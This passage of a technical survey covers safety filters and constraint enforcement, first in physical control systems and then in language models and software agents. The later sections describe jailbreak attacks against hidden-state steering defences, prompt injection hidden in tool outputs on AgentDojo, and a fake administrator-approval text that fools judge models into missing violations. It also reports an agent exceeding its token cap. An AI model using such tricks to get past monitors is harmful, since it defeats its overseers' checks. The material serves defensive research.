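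Nonlinear MPC has also run in a car. *In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* describes experiments with a modified production vehicle on a dynamometer and a test track. The controller kept the engine's state within its limits, but it ran on prototyping hardware, so the experiments don't show that it would fit on a production control unit.

### Commercial cooling

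*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building technology company Trane let a learning agent run two chiller plants, which often supply the cold water for air conditioning in large buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run, aiming to minimise energy use.

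The agent had to respect limits on its actions and on later sensor measurements:

| | Limits on actions | Limits on measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 59 | 24 |
| Simple example | A chiller's target temperature is at most 42 °F (5.6 °C) | A water temperature stays at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) |
| Check | Direct comparison | Prediction by ten neural networks |
| Guarantee | The agent never recommends an action that breaks them | Holds only if the predictions are right |

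At each decision, the agent worked through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action limits.
2. The networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited measurements for each candidate over the next 15 minutes.
3. The agent discarded a candidate if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation broke a limit. With an average of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, for example, the candidate would fail the 45 °F limit.
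4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions, it instead tried a promising but uncertain candidate in order to learn more.

The agent considered only permitted actions, so it never projected one. Searching a list also works when a choice must be a whole number, such as running one, two or three pumps. A single polytope can't express that restriction.

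If no candidate was left, the agent handed control back to the existing rule-based controller. The agent also handed back control if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. An operator then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume.

#### Savings and violations

Each test lasted three months, and the agent and the rule-based controller alternated daily. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, probably because there is little to optimise when equipment runs near its maximum capacity.

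The agent kept measurements within their limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. Both broke some limits, sometimes because the limits were too tight. Luo and colleagues had designed the agent to allow small violations of these limits, which they considered impossible to guarantee. The trial is good evidence that a learning agent can save energy without breaking limits much more often than the controller it replaces, but it does not show hard constraint enforcement on temperatures or flows.

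#### Getting the limits right

The building managers had never needed to write down their limits so precisely. Some of the resulting inequalities contradicted each other, so the agent occasionally had no permitted action. In other cases, the agent's limits ruled out sensible actions that the rule-based controller took. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these limits. They also found sensors whose units differed from those in the limits.

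The rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions throughout the historical data, so a network could predict temperatures accurately without relying on the actions. Such a network forecasts the same temperatures for every candidate action, and the filter can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this problem, so the team tested whether the predictions changed as expected when one action changed. They improved the networks by selecting their inputs and training only on data the agent had produced.

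The team used hand-written rules, not the agent, to set the number of chillers running. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off requires knowing that the others can cope for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so a check based on them could have approved an action that caused trouble later, as with the cart.

The agent also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F, so the agent could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. This saves energy but is safe only if the sensor on the main pipe is accurate.

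#### Since the trial

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that the public evidence had grown little by March 2026. It still describes the work as two live field experiments instead of a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm resembles the data-centre one, which supports Google's description but doesn't show how often the data-centre system breaks its limits.

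### Power grids and storage

Power lines overheat if they carry too much. To a good approximation, the flow on each line is a linear function of the power each plant feeds in, so a line's limit becomes one row. Suppose plants at A and B supply a city at C, and three identical lines connect the three places. Two thirds of A's power takes the direct line to C, and one third goes through B. In the same way, one third of B's power goes through A. If the line from A to C can carry 100 MW, the row is

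(2/3)g_A + (1/3)g_B ≤ 100

where g_A and g_B are the plants' outputs in megawatts. With 120 MW from A and 90 MW from B, the line would carry 110 MW. Moving 30 MW of generation from A to B brings this down to exactly 100 MW. Operators of large US grids routinely solve problems of this type, with far more rows, about every five minutes to decide how much each plant should produce. As in a chemical plant, the optimiser itself proposes the actions. The linear approximation leaves out voltage limits, which need separate checks.

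Batteries are easier to protect than the cart. Suppose a 10 kWh battery holds 9.5 kWh and its controller decides every 15 minutes. The charging power must then be at most 2 kW. If losses are negligible, zero power keeps the charge constant, so every permitted charge level is also safe and checking one step ahead is enough. Heating is harder to keep within its limits, because a room loses heat in cold weather whatever the controller does. Markgraf and colleagues combined a battery with a heat pump in their building energy task, but only in simulation.

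### Aircraft and spacecraft

A spacecraft that docks with another has to keep its target in view of its sensors and arrive slowly. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky list both requirements among the constraints researchers have imposed with MPC. In two dimensions, both are easy to write as linear inequalities. If the sensor sees 15° to either side, the sideways offset may be at most 0.27 times the distance ahead, or 27 m at 100 m. The closing speed might be limited to 0.05 m/s plus 1% of the distance per second, which allows 1.05 m/s at 100 m and 0.05 m/s at contact. Near a fixed orbit, the relative motion of two satellites is approximately linear, so a linear model can turn these limits into linear constraints on the thruster commands.

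Automatic enforcement matters more far from Earth, because radio delays are too long for an operator to steer around an obstacle. Controllers that use model predictive control (MPC) are harder to certify than classical ones, because most control-system standards describe performance by stability margins and frequency responses. MPC engineers work with prediction horizons and invariant sets, and Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky note that translating between the two kinds of description is not simple.

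Runtime assurance has a strong record in aircraft, though mostly with human pilots. F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. The system repeatedly simulates a fixed escape manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, and flies it if waiting longer would bring the predicted path too close to the terrain. This is the simulated fallback method described earlier. The limit comes from a terrain map, which no single polytope could describe.

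In 2023, learned controllers also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over. A pilot is a sensible fallback for a test flight, but a designer can't prove from which states a pilot will always react in time. The flights are therefore better evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter than that an automatic filter can keep it safe.

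### Cars and wheeled machines

Adaptive cruise control has to keep a car far enough behind the one in front. For example, the minimum gap could be 5 m plus the distance travelled in 1.5 s. With gap d and speed v, this is the linear constraint 1.5v − d ≤ −5, which requires a gap of at least 35 m at 20 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so this constraint alone doesn't ensure that the car can always stop in time. The cruise control examples mentioned earlier, from MathWorks and from Wu and colleagues, were computer simulations rather than tests in cars.

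A reference governor can also correct a human driver. *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance* (2016) limits the load transfer ratio, which compares the loads on the left and right wheels:

(right load − left load)/(right load + left load)

The load transfer ratio is 0 when the left and right wheels carry equal loads and reaches 1 or −1 when the wheels on one side leave the ground. The governor predicts this ratio and changes the driver's steering angle if the ratio would exceed its limit. One version uses a set of linear models for different steering angles, and another uses a nonlinear model. The paper measures how well each version prevents violations and how closely it follows the driver's command, since a governor could avoid every rollover by never letting the vehicle turn. The evidence comes from simulated vehicles.

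An explicit reference governor continuously moves a controller's target towards the requested one while keeping the state and action within their limits. A computer can only move the target in steps, which could break this guarantee. In *Discrete-Time Implementation of Explicit Reference Governor*, Momani and Hosseinzadeh (2024) derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds, and they validate the method in simulations and experiments.

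*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) combines safe reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) for automated cars. A convex planner runs fast enough for driving but only finds paths close to its reference path. If the reference passes an obstacle on the left, the planner may never find a better route on the right. SRMPC therefore uses safe reinforcement learning to suggest a new reference, and the MPC then computes the motion.

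The 2021 racing filter mentioned at the start of the report was tested on a miniature remote-controlled car, driven by either a human or a neural network that had learned to imitate a driver. The filter kept the car within the track during aggressive driving. It uses a nonlinear model of the car, and its designers used convex approximations to compute the safe set.

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) uses a similar filter for a much larger machine. One learned policy proposes where the loader should go, and another controls its speed. The detailed learned model of the loader is too slow to run inside an optimiser, so the predictive safety filter uses a simpler formula for the speed-controlled machine and adds a conservative margin for the difference. The speed controller was trained only on the learned model, then ran on the real loader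 without further adjustment. This is a strong result for the speed controller, but it doesn't show whether the filter's margin is large enough.

On public roads, even a perfect filter can't prevent every collision, because another driver may cause one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that designers often weaken the requirement to legal or passive safety, under which the controlled vehicle isn't held responsible for violations that others make inevitable. A claim of zero violations in traffic therefore depends on which collisions are counted as violations.

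### Robots that learn under limits

#### A laboratory rig with one degree of freedom

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn on a physical machine with one degree of freedom (a single number, such as an angle, describes its position). Before training, they use a mathematical model and model predictive control (MPC) computations to find which actions are safe in each state. During and after training, a filter projects each proposed action onto the resulting feasible set. Solving an MPC problem at every step instead is often too slow for a machine that needs frequent commands.

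The agent explored successfully and its policy converged on the hardware. This is valuable evidence because unsafe exploration can damage a machine when the agent learns on it directly. This test is also about the easiest case for a set computed in advance. A grid like those used in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with 100 values per variable, would need 10⁶ entries to cover one joint's position, speed and action, and 10⁴² to cover those of a seven-joint arm. The rig is also nonlinear, so its feasible set may not be a polytope.

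#### Robot arms

Bagci and Bi (2026), in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, enforce force limits on robots that fit parts together. They compute the permitted actions from the current state of the robot's low-level controller. If that controller pushes with 1 N for every millimetre between the tool and its target position, a 20 N limit means that the target may be at most 20 mm ahead of the tool, and this bound moves with the tool. The method uses a formula, not an optimiser, to find the permitted set and project the action onto it. In peg insertion, gear meshing and nut threading, it prevented every violation of the force limit while keeping success rates high. In the example above, though, the formula limits only the force that the controller commands, and a hard impact could briefly push the actual force above 20 N.

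*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) applies limits to a learning agent's actions before an optimiser plans the motion. The agent might set a target position and speed for a robot's table tennis racket, and the optimiser can fail if the robot can't reach that target in time. With this method, the agent instead chooses a point in a simple fixed set, and radial scaling maps it to a target the optimiser can meet. Every feasible target remains available, and different points map to different targets, which avoids action aliasing. The feasible set must be convex, so the agent has to deal with obstacles itself. The table tennis experiments were simulations.

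*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests a controller that uses a learned function, rather than a verified set, to judge whether a state is safe. The controller planned 20 times a second as it moved a seven-joint arm carrying a 7.5 kg load around an obstacle. Its safety rate was 80%, compared with 30% for ordinary MPC and 40% for a baseline filter. The improvement is large, but a 20% failure rate is far too high for a hard constraint, especially as the researchers had slowed the arm to protect people and equipment.

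#### Drones and humanoids

SANDO's eighteen collision-free flights and Wikner and colleagues' small drone show that linear limits can work in flight, but neither drone had a learned controller. Schoellig and colleagues describe building safety filters into the training of learned quadrotor controllers. For humanoids, they cite work that rewards the agent for reducing a control Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the robot is from the desired motion. This reward doesn't block bad movements. The Unitree G1 in the CBF-RL experiments also ran without a filter after training, so its success is evidence only about the learned policy.

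### How much evidence comes from hardware

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of provably safe reinforcement learning, only a few of which included physical experiments. They counted a method as provably safe only if it gave hard guarantees during both training and operation. The cooling trial would not qualify, because its limits on measurements depended on learned predictions.

By October 2026, Schoellig and colleagues had listed practical applications of learning-based control in healthcare, robotics, energy, process control and wireless networks. Learning-based control is a much broader category, and the list doesn't show how many of these controllers had hard limits. For neural networks that imitate MPC, they still found only a few hardware applications, including power electronics, robots and production-grade control units for cars. Hardware evidence has become more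 varied since 2023, and the Salzburg rig adds a case of learning on the machine itself. But these sources don't give a new count to compare with the 47 studies.

The form of the limits also matters. The table covers the hardware tests above that used a learned component and enforced limits during operation:

| Test | Learned component | Enforcement | Form of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooling plants | Predictions of energy use and measurements | Search among permitted actions; rule-based fallback | Inequalities, some nonlinear, with whole-number choices |
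| One-degree-of-freedom rig | Policy | Projection onto a set computed in advance | Feasible set of a nonlinear system |
| Miniature racing car | Driving policy | Predictive safety filter | Track boundaries with a nonlinear car model |
| Seven-joint arm | Function that judges safety | Constraint inside MPC | Learned function |

None of these is a straightforward example of a learned controller whose actions are constrained by a polytope computed for a linear model. The strongest evidence for linear limits comes from plants and engines, where engineers understand both the controller and the limits. This evidence gives good reason to believe that the computations can run reliably on industrial hardware. There is much less evidence that a polytope can constrain the actions of an unverified neural network on a complicated machine for years. Outsiders may also find the research hard to reproduce,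 because only 38 of the 182 papers in the conference sessions that Schoellig and colleagues reviewed came with open-source code.

Product announcements can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because "safety limits" may refer to separate caps on each output, an alarm after a violation, or an operator with an off switch. DeepMind titled a 2018 announcement "Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control". Luo and colleagues tested a similar system, in which the agent could guarantee a limit on a chiller's setpoint, but a limit on the water temperature depended on a forecast. Buyers should ask which quantities each limit covers, whether the guarantee applies to the action or to its consequences, and what the machine does when no permitted action remains.

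## Applying polytopes to language models and software agents

Every limit so far has applied to a quantity that a sensor can measure or an actuator can deliver, but harmful text has no such quantity. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of its network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the text so far. In Llama2-7B, this list has 4,096 entries. These numbers have no units, so nobody can write down a safe maximum for them as an engineer would for a motor current.

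Researchers therefore learn the limits from examples. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as violence corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If this is right, a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries measures how strongly the text involves the concept, and capping that sum restricts the hidden state to a half-space.

Software agents, in which a language model acts through tools such as email or payment services, are in one respect easier to limit, because money, tokens and calls are already numbers.

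### The Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, present a method called the Safety Polytope, or SaP. It leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and learns a region of safe hidden states in three steps:

1. Run the model on texts labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden states h at one layer. In the tests against attacks this is layer 20, and every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe.
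2. Convert each hidden state into 16,384 features f with a concept encoder, a linear layer that replaces negative outputs with zero. A penalty keeps most features small, which helps to separate concepts that share the same entries of h.
3. Learn K half-spaces φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ, where both the coefficients φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ come from training.

Let sₖ = φₖᵀf − ξₖ, which is positive if the text violates facet k. Training minimises these losses, with a margin κ, plus penalties on large features and coefficients:

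- For a safe example, the sum of max(0, κ + sₖ) over all facets.
- For an unsafe example, max(0, κ − s_z), where z is one facet assigned to that example.

With κ = 1, a safe example with scores of −3 and −0.4 has a loss of 0.6 because it is too close to the second facet. An unsafe example with a score of 0.3 on its assigned facet has a loss of 0.7, whatever its other scores are, because violating one facet is enough to make a text unsafe. The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the facet it violates most, then randomly moves some to other facets they violate, so that the unsafe examples aren't concentrated on a few facets.

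At runtime, SaP computes the scores before the model produces each token. If any score is positive, SaP searches for a nearby hidden state that satisfies every row and passes that state to the remaining layers.

This resembles projection but is less exact. SaP takes 100 gradient steps on a loss that penalises violations, so the result may still lie outside the region. For two of the three models tested, the loss also rewards moving further inside than necessary. The region is a polytope only in the feature space. Because the encoder sets negative values to zero, the corresponding region of hidden states can be non-convex, in which case the closest safe state may not be unique.

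#### Results against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine methods of tricking a model into harmful answers. Eight came from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and the ninth was an adaptive attack not used in training. For each model, they trained SaP on 80% of the attack texts produced by the three most effective HarmBench methods.

The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The averages below the second row come from the paper's results for individual attacks.

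| Defence | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 / 45.8 | 55.8 / 63.4 | 27.6 / 52.7 |
| SaP, steering | 0.3 / 45.7 | 3.3 / 63.3 | 11.8 / 52.7 |
| SaP, writing "Sorry" instead of steering | under 0.1 / 44.6 | 0.2 / 28.5 | 11.5 / 51.2 |
| Steering with an ordinary neural classifier | 5.1 / 45.8 | 40.5 / 63.4 | 16.4 / 55.4 |
| Self Reminder | 0.7 / 45.8 | 18.6 / 22.9 | 18.8 / 22.9 |
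| Response Check | 2.8 / 45.8 | 16.9 / 65.1 | 28.6 / 55.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 5.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 65.1 | 17.3 / 55.4 |

Steering greatly reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of MMLU accuracy. Its main advantage over refusing whenever a facet was violated is that it keeps the model useful. Refusing stopped slightly more attacks on average, but it made Ministral refuse so many exam questions that its score fell by more than half.

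Qwen2's average combines very different results. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, with or without SaP, but SaP cut the average success rate of the other eight methods from 18.5% to 0.8%. Chen and colleagues report that SaP can make Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks. An incoherent answer isn't harmful, so some of Ministral's improvement may come from broken text rather than sensible replies.

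The ordinary classifier recognised unsafe hidden states in Llama2 more accurately than the polytope did (97% against 91%), but steering with it worked much worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that an explicit geometric model matters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry, because the two classifiers also learned from different loss functions.

#### The case for several facets

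Chen and colleagues value the method because it works after training, doesn't change the model, and shows which constraint a text violates. They trained 50 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 texts in 14 categories of harm, without giving SaP the categories. Some facets still specialised, including one that responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. An operator could use this specialisation to see why SaP intervened, which they couldn't tell from a single safety score.

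The concept encoder matters for some models. Seven attacks on Ministral had an average success rate of 51.5% without it and 1.7% with it, while Qwen2 did about equally well either way. Adding facets stopped helping after about 20 to 30, and many were almost never violated in training.

### Fewer planes, or other shapes

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) examine that redundancy in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, where they trained a separate classifier for each BeaverTails category. With random starting directions on Qwen2-1.5B, the best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25, so a designer had to search for it each time. In categories such as violence, extra planes mostly duplicated existing ones and left accuracy unchanged.

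The proposed remedy is a sparse autoencoder, which converts a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once. A second network can reconstruct the hidden state from these features. The algorithm groups the unsafe examples into clusters in this feature space and starts one plane from each cluster. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it chose two planes for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. On Qwen2-1.5B, it was less accurate than the search. Average accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best result of the search, and accuracy for child abuse fell from 93% to 83%.

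Uehara and colleagues also test curved boundaries. They replace each half-space with a cone around a cluster of unsafe states, and the safe region is everything outside the cones. When all categories were tested together, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the polytope reached 94.0%. They attribute the polytope's lower score to the very different scales of its rows, so rescaling the rows might close the gap. With cones, the safe region is also no longer convex, which makes the nearest safe state harder to find. They tried cylinders too, but these did not improve on the polytope for any category on Qwen2-1.5B.

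The results of a small moderation test were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Qwen2-1.5B alone blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts and answered 96.5% of helpful ones. With the polytope added, it blocked 84.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 89.3% of helpful ones. Checking a hidden state took 0.18 ms, compared with about 59 ms for a separate language model used as a classifier. Uehara and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the classifier or measure whether cones affect the model's other abilities.

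### How far the analogy with control goes

SaP and the cart's filter both check a list of inequalities, but they have little else in common:

| | Cart | SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | The wall, the speed limit and the brakes | Labelled examples |
| Model of the next step | x⁺ = Ax + Bu | None |
| Set in which the limits can be kept forever | The 14-sided polytope | None |
| What the correction changes | The acceleration | The hidden state itself |

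SaP combines a geometric classifier of hidden states with a way of changing those states. It evaluates only the current state, whereas the cart's filter rejects actions that lead to trouble later. A model could therefore begin an answer with harmless steps that all lie inside the region and still be heading for a harmful conclusion. Labelling every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe may help the facets capture some early signs of this, but it doesn't establish that a safe continuation exists.

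Chen and colleagues motivate the use of a polytope with a result about constrained Markov decision processes. If several policies keep their expected costs within set limits, any mixture of them does too, and these mixtures form a polytope. The result concerns averages over whole runs of a policy, so it doesn't prove that the safe hidden states at a single token form a polytope. They acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory.

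Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, go a step closer to control. They criticise SaP for its linear boundaries, its slow optimisation and the difficulty of adding new constraints without retraining. Their method learns curved barriers b(h) and treats the change in the hidden state from one token to the next as an action u. It then picks the u closest to the model's own change that satisfies

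∇b(h)ᵀu + αb(h) ≥ 0

The method computes the answer with a formula, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP. Tran and colleagues tested the method on four model families and ten attacks and report large reductions in attack success.

The assumed dynamics are very permissive because they let the filter move the hidden state in any direction. The filter can therefore also hold the state still, which makes every safe region control invariant by assumption. In reality, the language model computes the next hidden state from the next token, and the filter has to correct it again. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property, which no one has proved.

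### Budgets for software agents

Spending limits suit polytopes much better. Suppose an agent buys supplies and rents cloud computing for a small company:

| Limit on | Budget ($) | Spent so far ($) | Left ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| Cloud computing | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Both together | 400 | 350 | 50 |

With two more rows to rule out negative spending, these limits form a polytope with five sides, like the one for the two motors. If the agent proposes $40 of supplies and $30 of computing, each amount is within its own budget, but together they exceed the joint limit by $20. Projection would reduce both by $10. That rarely makes sense for purchases, since a shop won't sell a $40 item for $30, so the filter should block the order and have the agent propose another.

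The new total is exactly the old total plus the purchase, so a check one step ahead is enough, as with the battery's charge. That check is not enough if the agent can make lasting commitments. If rented servers cost r dollars an hour and take two hours to shut down, the filter has to keep c + 2r ≤ 200, where c is the amount already spent on computing. The hourly cost plays the same role as the cart's speed.

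#### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) builds such limits into a formal contract. Besides resources, the contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, time limit, success criteria and reasons for termination. Each resource has its own cap, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external costs, and together these caps form a box. When an agent delegates work, a conservation law adds a joint limit for each resource, so that all agents together may not use more than the original budget. The coordinator usually keeps 10–15% in reserve, and agents that finish early return what they haven't used.

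A monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. In a test with three cooperating agents, one agent used 56,000 tokens against a cap of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials because they count the budgets handed out, not the tokens used. A designer can prevent such overshoots by adding a safety margin, as is done for disturbances. If the cap is 40,000 tokens and a single call can use at most 20,000, the monitor should block new calls once the agent has used more than 20,000.

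In another experiment, agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems. Contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. Ye and Tan note that the drop is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token cap was 50,000, far above typical use, so the savings probably came mostly from allowing three rounds of revision instead of six and from telling the agents their remaining budget.

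### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce if it allows or blocks each tool call before the call takes effect. The gate must prevent every violation and never interfere with a sequence of actions that complies. Assuming it always receives correct answers to its questions about the facts, Ray proves that it can enforce a policy only if two conditions hold:

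- Every violation becomes definite at some particular action.
- The gate can recognise that action from what it has stored about the past.

A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets both conditions because the gate only needs a running total per recipient and day. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" does not meet both, because the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow when the agent proposes a payment. Allowing the payment risks a violation that can't be undone, and blocking it may stop a sequence that would have complied.

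Ray also studies whether a computer can analyse a set of rules in advance, for instance to find out whether they could ever be broken. No algorithm can do this for every policy that uses two counters that can increase, decrease and be tested for zero. An algorithm can do it if counters only increase and each is compared only with fixed numbers. The shopping budget fits this form, with a third counter for the combined total. A rule that computing may cost at most half as much as supplies does not fit, because it compares two counters. A gate can still check that rule during operation, but Ray's method for analysing policies in advance does not apply to it.

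#### When the gate relies on a judge

Numbers can be read from records, but a question such as "does this email contain personal data?" needs a judge, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate actions. Ray shows how to calibrate the threshold so that the expected risk stays below a target, if future violations resemble those used for calibration. This guarantee can be useless in practice, since all 23 judges tested with a target of 5% blocked everything. An attacker can also make violations differ from those used for calibration. Adding one 16-token text that claimed an administrator's approval raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

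Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so recorded runs without a gate don't show how a gate will perform. Ray reran an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. One gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it also stopped 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it.

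If the designer has a finite model of how the agent reacts to blocking, the achievable frequencies of each situation and decision form a polytope, and the designer can use a linear program to find the least disruptive blocking policy for a given level of risk. Such a model is rarely available for real agents.

### Rules about the order of actions

Many requirements for agents concern the order of events. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may leak them. Access permissions can't distinguish these cases, because the agent legitimately has permission for both actions. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent, its past steps, the proposed action and facts shared across all agents.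 Example policies include requiring human approval before any external message and keeping information about a pending deal away from the trading department. The framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

No polytope over amounts and rates can express rules such as a ban on sending external email after reading confidential data. A designer can add flags, with r = 1 after the agent has read confidential data and e = 1 for an external email, and require r + e ≤ 1. The inequality is trivial, but setting r correctly is difficult when information passes through several documents, summaries and other agents.

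*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph whose links show which events may have influenced others. The designer writes rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One rule blocks an external message if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, however many steps lie in between. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events and their links accurately, much as the cart's filter needs accurate information about the cart's state and sole control of the motor.

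On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. In a separate customer-service test, the median check took less than a millisecond. Palumbo and colleagues used a different agent from Ray's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. A designer can combine such rules with a budget polytope, using inequalities for amounts and Datalog for the flow of information.

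### Predictive guardrails

Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing, which can cause harm if the model is steering a car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues adapt both parts of the safety filter, the monitor and the fallback, to language models. Their system, ReGuard, learns to estimate the value V from a text description of the situation. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, V is the smallest future margin under the best actions. If the value for a proposed action is negative, the fallback replaces it with another.

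One test of ReGuard shows why a budget check sometimes has to consider later steps. A shopping agent starts with seven items worth $469.89 in the basket and can remove at most five before checkout, where the total must not exceed $50. An unprotected agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, it could no longer meet the budget, because even removing the two most expensive remaining items would have left $50.99. Its final total was $118.98, compared with $40.94 with ReGuard.

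ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, matching GPT-4o, a much larger model that had no special training. In a simulated driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that knew the car's exact state. But the monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues note that training requires a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe, which many agent tasks lack.

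A designer can write an exact filter for the shopping basket without a learned monitor. For each proposed removal, the filter adds up the prices of the items that would be left if the agent then used its remaining removals on the most expensive ones, and blocks the proposal if the total exceeds $50. The agent can still meet its budget if and only if the proposal passes this test. Learning is more useful for tasks such as driving from text descriptions, where no one can write down such a formula.
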